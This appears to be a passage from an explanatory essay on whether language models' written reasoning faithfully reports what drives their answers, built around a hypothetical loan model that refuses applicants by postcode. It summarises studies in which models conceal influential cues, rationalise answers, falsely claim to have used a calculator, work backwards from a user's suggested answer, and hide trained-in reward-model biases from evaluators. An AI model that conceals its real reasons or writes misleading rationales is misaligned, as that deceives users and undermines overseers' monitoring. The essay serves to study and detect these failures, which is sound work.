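The manager doesn't have to invent a cue for the loan model, because the postcode is already in the file. Suppose she takes 500 files that the model approves with an address across town, and changes only the postcode to one in the poorer district. The model now refuses 120 of them. When she runs the 500 original files again without changing anything, the model refuses 20. The postcode therefore accounts for about 100 of the 120 refusals. (She needs the second run because there are only two possible recommendations, so there is no uncued option from which to estimate chance.)

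If six of the 120 rationales acknowledge the postcode, the corrected rate is 6/100, or 6 per cent. The other 114 might cite low income, heavy debts or a recent change of job. The model approved the same files with these facts in them, so the manager can ask why they are grounds for refusal now. People's criteria also changed with the candidate in the hiring experiments, but those researchers had to compare different groups of people. The manager can have the model decide on both versions of the same file, with no memory of the first.

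It isn't enough to check whether the rationale changes along with the decision. Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, tested Alpamayo-R1-10B, a driving model that produces a planned path for the car along with written reasons. They blurred the front camera images, covered part of them, and compared the outputs before and after in 265 cases:

| | Path changed | Path did not change |
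|---|---|---|
| **Reasons changed** | 83.4% | 1.9% |
| **Reasons did not change** | 14.3% | 0.4% |

Mayumu and colleagues class the 83.4 per cent as faithful. They call the 14.3 per cent "silent failures" because someone monitoring only the written reasons would not notice that the car was going to behave differently. But when the researchers reran 100 scenes without blurring and changed only the random seed, the written reasons varied in 88 of them. Much of the 83.4 per cent could therefore be due to chance, and even when blurring does change the reasons, they may not identify what changed the path. The cue test is stricter because the rationale has to mention what the researcher altered.

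### What models leave out

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the cue test for chains of thought in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. For one cue, they rearranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always "(A)". The models' accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent across 13 tasks, and their explanations systematically failed to mention the pattern. In a task closer to the loan case, the models gave answers that matched social stereotypes but gave other reasons for them.

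Since then, developers have released *reasoning models*, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Their cues included a professor's opinion, invented metadata that contained the answer, and a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system and leaving it to decide whether to use the answer it found there. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports that when the models used a cue, Claude mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and R1 39 per cent. For the more worrying cues, such as unauthorised access, the rates were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1.

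The researchers expected that a model would disclose more if it relied more on its chain of thought. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding problems, rewarding it for correct final answers. At first, the mention rate rose by 63 per cent of its starting value on one set of questions and by 41 per cent on another. It then levelled off, and much more training did not raise it above 28 per cent on one set and 20 per cent on the other.

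In another experiment, they rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that the cues pointed to. It learned to do this more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most test settings it disclosed that it had used the cues in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. Instead, it often wrote an argument for the wrong answer. In Anthropic's illustration, the model answers a medical question about which of four things increases cancer risk. A cue points to "fish", and the model writes a long case for fish without mentioning the cue.

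Anthropic points out that these were contrived multiple-choice quizzes, which the models may not have needed a chain of thought to answer. On harder tasks, a model might need to write down what it relies on in order to reach its answer.

Newer models have done better, at least on a similar test. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models with published weights on 498 questions, using six types of cue. The models switched to the cued answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the cue in 69.7 per cent of those cases, with rates from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size made little difference. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which uses only 5.1 billion parameters at a time, scored 84.9 per cent, while QwQ-32B, which uses 32 billion, scored 56.3 per cent. The newest of these models date from early 2026, and the figures don't cover closed models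 from companies such as Anthropic and Google.

Young found a mention rate of 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek R1, almost twice the 39 per cent that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests three explanations: the cues were more explicit, DeepSeek may have updated the model, and the judge may have used a broader definition of acknowledgement. A mention rate therefore depends on the cues and the method of judging as well as the model, so comparing rates from different studies can mislead.

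How the rationales are judged matters a great deal. In Young's main analysis, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each rationale relied on the cue to reach its answer. A second method accepted any rationale that contained telltale words, such as "the professor said", and passed the rest to a panel of three other models.

| Cue | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
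|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from a protected database | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap is widest for the professor's opinion. A rationale can mention that opinion but present the answer as independently reached, which implies that the opinion had no influence. Counting words would wrongly credit such a rationale with disclosing the influence.

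Young also compared the chain of thought with the final answer shown to the user. A rough keyword search found references to the cue in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, but the questions called for a single choice, and a short answer may leave out all of the reasoning. Either way, a bank manager with access to the chain of thought might learn about an influence that the applicant could not discover from the letter.

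### Contradictory answers without a cue

Failures found with added cues might be artificial, since researchers choose the cues. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for failures in ordinary questions with nothing added. They asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of yes/no questions. The questions in each pair differed only in the order of the items, so the correct answer to one was yes and to the other no.

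For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina is in the southern, and correctly answered no. When they reversed the question, the same reasoning should have led to yes. Instead, the model reasoned that "south of" is not meaningful for places on different continents, and answered no again. It gave this wrong answer in 126 of 200 attempts. Each argument looks acceptable by itself, but comparing hemispheres can't explain both answers.

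To avoid counting random mistakes, the researchers asked each question ten times and called a pair unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to that whole group of questions, such as those comparing the lengths of books, leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 per cent.
- It did worse on the question whose correct answer went against that leaning.

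GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.49 per cent, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42 per cent. Reasoning models had much lower rates, with 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek R1, 0.14 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.04 per cent (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. Earlier versions of the study gave rates between 3.2 and 19.6 per cent, which fell after the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions.

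Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore did very well in this study, although it left out three quarters of the cues that influenced it in Anthropic's. The results are compatible because Chen and colleagues counted only answers that an influence had already changed, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted every pair, including the great majority in which no hidden leaning affected the outcome. A model can be rarely affected by hidden influences and also rarely disclose them when it is.

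The contradictions might also arise because changing the order of a question changes which facts the model recalls, in which case each rationale could accurately report the facts it used. This might explain pairs in which the model gives a film two different release dates, but not pairs in which it keeps the same facts and changes the argument, as with the river. Among the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, a median of 18 per cent were of this second kind. The other pairs are weaker evidence, although Arcuschin and colleagues think the changes in the facts are too selective to be accidental differences in recall.

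They also examined correct answers to problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics exam. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers *n* the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one example for *n* = 2, which failed, and then claimed that "careful examination" had ruled out every *n* above 1. Its text contained no such examination. All three developers' reasoning models took fewer unacknowledged shortcuts of this kind than their ordinary models.

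The manager could also use the paired method, by asking the loan model whether applicant A is a better risk than applicant B and then whether B is a better risk than A. If both answers are no, the applicants may just be equally good risks. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that unfaithfulness is harder to detect in matters of judgement like this, where several arguments may be reasonable.

### Editing the chain of thought

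The tests so far alter the question. Another kind leaves the question alone and alters the chain of thought, to see whether the answer depends on it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, developed four such tests. Applied to the loan model's notes, in which an income of 1,500 a month leaves only 100 after repayments and rent, they would look like this:

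| Edit | Example | What it would mean if the result changed |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the notes short | Keep only the line about 1,500 a month | The later steps affect the recommendation |
| Insert a mistake | Change 1,500 to 4,000 and let the model continue | The recommendation depends on the income in the notes |
| Paraphrase | Reword the notes but keep the figures | The exact wording carried something beyond its plain meaning |
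| Substitute filler | Replace the notes with a row of dots | The content of the notes mattered, and not just the extra computing time |

Lanham and colleagues tried these edits on a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. How much the answers depended on the text varied widely. The chain of thought changed the final answer more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions. Filler text did not improve accuracy and paraphrasing made little difference, so any benefit from the chain of thought seems to have come from its content.

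On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters more often changed its answer after reasoning than the 175-billion-parameter model did. The larger model could probably answer many of the questions without writing out its reasoning. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a less capable model may sometimes be the better choice when faithful reasoning is important. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) points out that this finding came from one family of models, and asks whether others show the same pattern.

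Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, ran a more precise version on GPT-OSS-20B, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. They gave it 256 additions of three-digit numbers, such as 111 + 435, which it solves in steps: 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. If they changed 511 to 611 at the start of the second step, a model that used that number should have written 641 next. Averaged over all the steps tested, the output followed the altered number 39.3 per cent of the time. Even when the model just had to copy the finished sum into its answer, it copied an altered sum only about half of the time and otherwise gave the original one.

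Kang and colleagues then let the model continue writing after the edit, and read 60 of the results. The model pointed out the error and corrected it in 73.3 per cent of them, and carried it through to a wrong total in 3.3 per cent. In the rest, it reached the right total without acknowledging the error, either by dropping the wrong figures or by adding an unnecessary step to offset them. For example, after the researchers inserted a stray 500 into one sum, the model turned 252 + 175 into 252 + 500 − 325.

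A researcher who looks only at the final answer will miss these differences. A model that openly corrects a mistake and one that silently ignores it both reach the original total, although only the second was clearly not using its notes. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a design that prevents such corrections by corrupting a step and deleting everything after it.

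### Omission and denial

The main objection to the cue test is that omitting something is different from saying something false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that any short text must omit most of what happens in a network, so a rationale that doesn't mention the cue may still be accurate about what it includes. They reproduced the usual result with three small models, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, whose rationales omitted the cue in at least 80 per cent of cases. They then looked for signs that these rationales were faithful in other ways.

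One sign was that models sometimes mention the cue when given more attempts. Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 answers per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* switched answers would come with a rationale that mentioned the cue. For Gemma and the professor cue, this chance was close to 90 per cent at *k* = 16. But if each rationale independently had only a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the cue, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would still be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89 per cent. The applicant, who gets only one letter, would then have a 13 per cent chance of seeing the cue mentioned.

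Zaman and Srivastava reply that if disclosure were random, extra attempts should increase it by a similar amount for every type of cue, but they made little difference for the metadata cue. This doesn't settle the matter, because a cue that the model mentions once in a thousand attempts would have less than a 2 per cent chance of being mentioned in 16 attempts.

Their stronger evidence is that a rationale can carry a cue's influence without mentioning it. To show this, they combined questions with rationales written for a different version of the question. In the loan case, the manager could do this with two postcodes and two sets of notes, neither of which mentions the postcode. Suppose the chances of refusal are:

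| | Notes written for the address across town | Notes written for his own address |
|---|---|---|
| **File shows the address across town** | 10% | 40% |
| **File shows his own address** | 30% | 70% |

Changing the postcode but keeping the first set of notes raises the chance of refusal from 10 to 30 per cent, so the *direct effect* of the postcode is 20 points. Keeping the address across town but using the notes written for his own address raises the chance from 10 to 40 per cent, so the *indirect effect*, which passes through the notes, is 30 points. Perhaps his address led the model to use a higher rent figure in the notes.

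Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects for all three small models with the professor cue. With metadata that stated the answer, the direct effect was usually larger. The model they used to detect mentions of the cue caught only 31 per cent of them. When they repeated some of their other tests using only rationales that contained none of the cue's words, the conclusions did not change.

This evidence shows that such notes aren't always an afterthought, but it doesn't show that they give readers the information they need. Notes that include an assumed high rent accurately describe a step towards refusal, but omit that the postcode led to the assumption. A summary can leave out minor factors, but the cue test selects cases in which the answer would probably have been different without the cue. A summary that leaves out the deciding factor is a poor one, even if the rest is accurate. Lack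 of space doesn't seem to explain the omission either, since Chen and colleagues found that rationales that omitted the cue were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it.

Sometimes the model makes a false statement. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites earlier research in which models wrote that they saw no hints in a question while demonstrably using one. A mention rate counts a denial the same as silence, although a denial is worse. A better test would record denials separately, or would have people read the rationale and predict whether changing the postcode will change the answer. The prediction test would also catch rationales that mislead without saying anything false.

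### Influences that are not considerations

A cue might also change an answer without the model taking it into account. A defender of the model could then use Sandis's reply about the stockings, and claim that the rationale lists the considerations the model acted on while the cue was only a cause of the answer.

This defence could be true in some cases, and the cue test can't rule it out, but it is hard to believe when the cue's meaning affects the answer. If a sentence naming option B moves answers to B, and the same sentence naming C moves them to C, the model is using the information in the sentence and isn't just reacting to extra text. The defence is more plausible when the examples are rearranged so that the answer is always "(A)", because that pattern contains no claim about the question.

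Even where the defence succeeds, it does not show that the rationale is faithful. Faithfulness concerns what produced the output, and that includes causes the model never considered. An applicant who reads a rationale citing low income will expect a higher income to help, and he will be wrong whether the model considered his postcode or was only influenced by it.

Asking for a rationale can itself be one of these influences, as Sarkar noted, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit a model's explanations of its own predictions. A researcher can reduce the problem by making the same request with and without the cue. The result then applies to decisions that come with a rationale. If the bank normally asks for a recommendation without a rationale, the manager can't assume that the model reaches it the same way.

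### What dependence on the text leaves open

The editing tests have the opposite weakness. A text can be necessary for an answer and still omit something else that was necessary. Even if changing 1,500 to 4,000 in the notes turns the refusal into an approval, the postcode may have mattered too.

The stated reasoning can also be correct when the answer does not depend on it. Someone who knows by heart that 4 + 7 = 11 can write out correct working that had no effect on the answer. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the answer is settled can still be faithful, and that reasoning which affects the answer can be unfaithful. In the first case, a model might work out the answer internally and then write out the same steps. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models mostly gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought when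 they already strongly favoured that answer, whereas unfaithful reasoning was more common when they had only a weak preference.

Editing can also change the process being measured. An altered number in a sum is a mistake, and a model that detects it may stop relying on its notes. Kang and colleagues tested this on the second addition in their problems, where the output followed the altered number only 21.1 per cent of the time. When they made the network's attention follow its pattern from an undisturbed run, the rate rose to 73.3 per cent. So if the loan model still refuses after the manager changes 1,500 to 4,000, it may never have used the figure, or it may have detected that 4,000 a month doesn't match the file. The recommendation is the same either way, and only the activity inside the network could show which happened.

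## Tracing a rationale to the model's internal computation

To see what the loan model did with the altered figure in its notes, researchers have to look inside the network.

### Reading activity and altering it

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every piece of text, and the next layer computes its own from these. Researchers can record the activations while the model handles a loan file, and can also change some of them partway through and let the computation continue.

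A **probe** is a simple formula that predicts something from activations. Suppose, for simplicity, that each list of activations has only two numbers. Just before the model writes anything, the activations average (4, 1) for files it goes on to refuse and (1, 2) for files it approves. Subtracting the approval average from the refusal average gives (3, −1), a direction that points from approval towards refusal. To score a new file with activations (3, 1), we multiply the matching numbers and add the results, which gives (3 × 3) + (−1 × 1) = 8. The average refusal scores 11 and the average approval scores 1. Since 8 is closer to 11, the probe predicts refusal.

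A probe can predict well even if the model doesn't use what the probe detects. The postcode is in the file, so a probe could probably recover it from the activations whether or not it affects the recommendation. Likewise, anyone could read the postcode on the loan officer's copy of the file, but that is no evidence that she considered it.

**Steering** tests whether the activity affects the recommendation. If researchers subtract (3, −1) from the new file's activations, the result is (0, 2), which is on the approval side. If the model now recommends the loan, activity along that direction helps determine its recommendation. This is stronger evidence than a prediction because the researchers have changed only the activity. The manager used the same logic when she changed only the postcode.

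Steering can mislead too, because a large enough change will disrupt any computation. Researchers therefore also try changes of the same size in random directions. If those reverse the recommendation just as often, the direction the probe found has no special effect on it.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers who train a probe have to decide in advance what to look for. **Circuit tracing** instead tries to map the steps between a prompt and a response. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, as follows:

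1. **Build a more readable copy.** A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers trained a second network to imitate the original using 30 million *features*, few of which are active at once. Many of them respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas.
2. **Draw a graph.** For one prompt, the graph shows which active features strengthened or weakened which others, and how they affected the output.
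3. **Simplify it.** The researchers removed features that made little difference and grouped those with related meanings.
4. **Test it on the original model.** They suppressed or replaced a group of features and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

For example, Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contains a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". So Claude uses the intermediate step, although the graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

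For the sum 36 + 59, the graph shows two calculations running in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other calculation finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. The model combines these results to get 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

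When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. But when the researchers traced the answer in that same conversation, they again found the features for the parallel calculations.

An experiment with academic references confirms that the last-digit features affect the model's output. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of volume 36 is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, so it ends in 5. When the researchers substituted the feature for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction of the year changed from 1995 to 1998.

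Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model acquired the two abilities. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, while training directly shaped its method of adding. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who explain a choice with a widely shared theory. Claude's explanation justifies its answer, because carrying the 1 proves that the sum is 95. But the explanation is mostly wrong as a report of how Claude reached the answer, although Claude's actual method also uses the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5.

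### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues also traced three pieces of written reasoning. In one, Claude needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph shows that it did work out the square root of 64. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The researchers found no sign of a calculation in the graph, so it seems to have guessed.

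In the last example, Claude had to multiply the same cosine by 5, but the user said he had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. According to the graph, it got 0.8 by dividing the user's answer by 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", Claude moved away from 0.8. When they changed the user's answer, Claude's reasoning changed to reach the new one. The same change did not affect Claude's answer in the square-root example, although Claude second-guessed itself on the way.

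A reader would have trouble detecting this from the text, because each step follows from the one before. Editing the text might not reveal it either. If a researcher changed 0.8 to 0.6, the model might well continue to 3, and its answer would seem to depend on the written calculation, even though that calculation depended on the user's answer.

The loan model could do the same. If the postcode has already pushed it towards refusal, it could choose a rent figure high enough to leave the applicant with too little money. The arithmetic in its notes would then be correct and lead to refusal, but the notes would still be a rationalisation.

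These examples show that a model can reason backwards, but not how often it does so. The researchers chose the prompts with a clear idea of what they might find, and they say that their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. Even then, the graphs capture a small fraction of what happens in the model. The graphs also treat the model's *attention* (the mechanism that moves information from one part of the text to another) as fixed, so they don't explain why Claude used the user's answer at all.

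### Answers that precede the reasoning

Probes take less work than circuit tracing, so researchers can apply them to many questions and measure how early an answer is present. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes on five small non-reasoning models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The probes were trained to predict which of two answers the model would give at the end, using only the activations at the last point before the chain of thought.

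The usual measure of such a probe is its *AUC*, the probability that it gives a random case that ended in "yes" a higher score than a random case that ended in "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The last column below shows the change in accuracy when the models wrote out their reasoning, averaged across the five models.

| Task | AUC of the probes | Average gain in accuracy from reasoning |
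|---|---|---|
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.99 to 1.00 | 1.2 points |
| Is this behaviour acceptable? | 0.99 to 1.00 | −0.2 points |
| Is this statement about sport plausible? | 0.81 to 0.96 | 9.4 points |
| Does this conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.69 to 0.88 | 9.7 points |

Cox and colleagues suggest that models work out the answers to the logic problems during the chain of thought, which would leave less for a probe to find beforehand. This explanation fits the sports questions less well, because reasoning improved accuracy on them by almost as much, yet the probes could usually predict the answer.

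A more direct test is to replace the chain of thought with a row of dots. This changed at most 20 per cent of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when Cox and colleagues substituted reasoning that implied the wrong answer, between 52 and 78 per cent of the answers about anachronisms changed. The early answer was easiest to detect on these questions, so the chain of thought can still change an early answer.

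On harder questions, a probe may reveal little that the chain of thought doesn't already show. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At each stage of the chain of thought, it compared how well a probe and another model reading the text so far could predict the final answer. On general-knowledge questions, the probe was highly accurate from the start, while the text did not reveal the answer until later. On graduate-level science questions, both predictions began near chance and improved together, which suggests that the reasoning models were still working out the answer. This contrast was clearer in R1 than in GPT-OSS.

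Boppana and colleagues call text *performative* when it still reads like deliberation after the model has settled on an answer. Stopping the models early cut up to 80 per cent of the text on the general-knowledge questions with similar accuracy, but only 30 per cent on the science questions. Visible changes of mind, such as backtracking and sudden realisations, were mostly not performative, since they appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe also detected large shifts.

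If a probe predicts refusal before the loan model begins its notes, the manager learns that the model reached its recommendation early, but not why. The probe would predict refusal whether the model had reacted to a low income or to a postcode. The early prediction also doesn't show that the notes are unfaithful, because reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can still be accurate.

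### Changing the answer before the reasoning

If the early answer matters, changing it should change the final one. Cox and colleagues pushed the activations towards the wrong answer on questions the models had answered correctly. In every combination of model and task, this reversed more answers than random changes of the same size did. As the random changes grew, they tended to reverse about half of the answers, as one would expect if the models were choosing answers at random.

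The chains of thought that accompanied the reversed answers show how a model accommodates a conclusion it would not otherwise have reached. In one, the model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which made a statement about him seem plausible. Another model correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall and then rejected the claim that limes were the cheapest. In a random sample of 200 reversed answers, GPT-5-mini classified the reasoning as follows:

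| | The answer follows from the reasoning | The answer does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| **Everything stated is true** | 5 | 40 |
| **Something stated is false** | 47 | 108 |

The 47 cases look most like rationalisation, because the model wrote something false that supported the answer. In more than half of the sample, however, the reasoning was false and didn't support the answer either, so steering had often just damaged it. (The five apparently sound cases must be errors by GPT-5-mini, since all 200 answers were wrong.)

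The results for reasoning models are mixed. Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on GPT-OSS-20B and could hardly change its answers, even on the one task where the probe still worked well. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They studied whether a model would call a *tool*, meaning an outside program such as a weather service, or reply without one. Before the models wrote any reasoning, probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 on each of two sets of questions. At its strongest, steering reversed between 11 and 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model, the questions and whether it pushed towards or away from calling a tool, while steering along a direction taken from an unrelated task reversed none.

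In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explains that it can't play music. With steering, it notes the same problem, suggests that the user may want the volume tool after all, and sets the volume to 100. Two other models classified how the reasoning changed in cases like this. On one set of questions, their classifications agreed for 58 decisions that Qwen3-4B switched from no tool call to a tool call under steering. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B invented a fact, a setting or a wish of the user's to justify the call. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it on weak grounds.

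Steering produced a tool call more often when Qwen3-4B reasoned first (62 per cent of these cases) than when it did not (29 per cent). But Esakkiraja and colleagues kept steering the model while it wrote, so a longer text may simply have given the steering more opportunities to take effect. Cox and colleagues also steered the model while it wrote, including when it wrote its final answer. Both experiments therefore show that activity along the probe's direction affects the outcome. To show that the activity present *before* the reasoning determines the outcome, researchers would have to alter only that activity.

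Researchers can also steer which tool a model chooses. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering switched the model to the intended tool in 56 to 78 per cent of the pairs tested, across eight models. Averaging the activations from two example requests was enough to represent a tool.

For the loan model, the most useful version of the experiment would test the grounds for the decision rather than the decision itself. Researchers could record how the model's activations differ between files with the two postcodes, remove that difference from the activations for the applicant's file, and see whether the model still refuses the loan. If the refusal disappeared, and random changes of the same size did not have that effect, this would be good evidence that the postcode helped produce the refusal.

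### Asking a model for its weights

To check whether a language model can correctly say why it did something, researchers need to know the actual reason. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by giving models preferences that the researchers had chosen. They compared the weights each model stated with the weights fitted to its choices, a method that Morris, one of the team, had used with people.

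The researchers invented 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chooses between flats that differ in size, ceiling height and three other attributes. For each character, they drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute. The character always picks the option with the higher weighted total.

They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without ever showing the models the weights. New choices confirmed that both models had learned the preferences well. The correlation between the intended weights and those fitted to the models' own choices was 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.)

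Next, the researchers asked each model how heavily it was weighting the attributes. In a second round of training, they showed the models correct reports for half of the characters, then asked about the other half.

| Correlation between reported and fitted weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original model, which had never seen the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
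| Reports after further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one set of numbers that the other accounts for. Training GPT-4o on correct reports raised this share from about 29 to 55 per cent. The training also improved the models' reports about preferences they already had.

The models could not have guessed the weights from common sense, because the weights were random, or inferred them from their earlier choices, because the researchers asked for choices and reports in separate conversations. But training on choices may have taught the models to describe their preferences without giving them access to the process of choosing, and Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models were introspecting.

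Other experiments leave similar room for doubt. Plunkett and colleagues cite work by Binder and others in which each model, after training, predicted its own answers better than another model could. But a model can do that by working out what it would answer and then describing the answer, without any information about why it would give that answer. In other experiments, Lindsey inserted concepts into a model's activity, and the model's reports were often wrong.

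Suppose the bank's model reported weights as accurately as GPT-4o did after both rounds of training. Its reports would help the manager decide which attributes to investigate first. They could still be badly wrong about the postcode, because they would leave almost half of the variation in the weights unexplained. They would also describe the model's decisions in general, not its refusal of this applicant. Nobody had trained Plunkett's models to avoid mentioning particular attributes, whereas a bank might train its model not to mention postcodes.

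### What a model is able to put into words

More recently, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) that a model can report only a privileged part of its internal activity. The idea comes from a theory of the brain. As Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains, people can describe and control a plan to go shopping, but not the processing that adjusts their posture as they read.

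MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace* (2026) describes a tool called the *Jacobian lens*, which estimates how much a given pattern of activity affects what a model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. The lens picks out concepts the model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. Gurnee and colleagues, who built the tool, found that the model can also use these concepts flexibly and in deliberate reasoning, but that most of its processing does not involve them.

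In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) place the reportable activity in a band of the network's middle layers. They had several rounds of discussion with one of the study's researchers before writing the commentary, and the study changed partly in response to their questions, so the commentary is informed criticism but not an independent replication.

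It was hard to tell whether the loan officer had noticed the postcode's influence. If the finding holds up, it could help answer that question for the model, because researchers could look for the district among the concepts the model was ready to express while it wrote about rent. If the district was there, the model could have mentioned it, and the omission would need some other explanation. If the postcode affected the refusal only through other activity, asking the model about it would be as unhelpful as asking Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers about the position of the stockings. Finding the district there would not by itself show that it was the model's motivating reason, because the model could have a concept ready without using it in the decision.

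### When training rewards the text

Training can determine whether a model writes down what it is able to report. Suppose that when the loan model refuses someone because of a postcode, 30 per cent of its rationales say so and 70 per cent cite affordability instead. A judge, who might be a person or another model, scores each rationale by how reasonable it sounds. Rationales about affordability score two points higher on average. Developers then train the model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before. In a standard version of this training, the ideal result for two kinds of text is:

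> new odds = old odds × *e*^(difference in score ÷ *β*)

*e* is about 2.718, and *β* sets how strongly the penalty restrains the model. With *β* at 1, the odds of mentioning the postcode fall from 30/70, or about 0.43, to 0.43 × *e*⁻², or about 0.06. The model now mentions the postcode in about 5 per cent of these rationales. It still refuses the same people for the same reason, because the scores depended only on the rationales' text.

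This kind of training selects a rationale as a public reason, based on how well it justifies the refusal to its audience. This can make the rationale a better justification but worse evidence of what produced the refusal.

Penalising bad reasons has a similar problem. If developers lower the model's score whenever it cites a postcode, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer using postcodes or by no longer mentioning them, which is probably the smaller change.

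Lindsey and colleagues examined a model whose developers had applied this pressure. Its training data included descriptions of odd biases in the automated scoring systems used in training, and Samuel Marks and others had trained it to cater to some of them. It then began to cater to others without direct training, for example by ending a poem with an extra verse about the poem. The developers also penalised it for mentioning these biases, so it did not disclose them when asked. Circuit tracing still found a feature representing the biases. The feature was active in all 100 conversations tested, but in only one of 100 cases when the same short messages appeared without the conversational format. Suppressing this and related features reduced the probability of starting the extra verse from about 48 to 12 per cent. The researchers had the advantage of knowing what the developers had trained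 into the model.

In September 2026, OpenAI said it keeps chains of thought away from automated graders during reinforcement learning. The graders score the answer, so the model isn't directly rewarded for writing reasoning they would score highly. OpenAI also found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become less monitorable, meaning it is less useful for checking what the model is doing.

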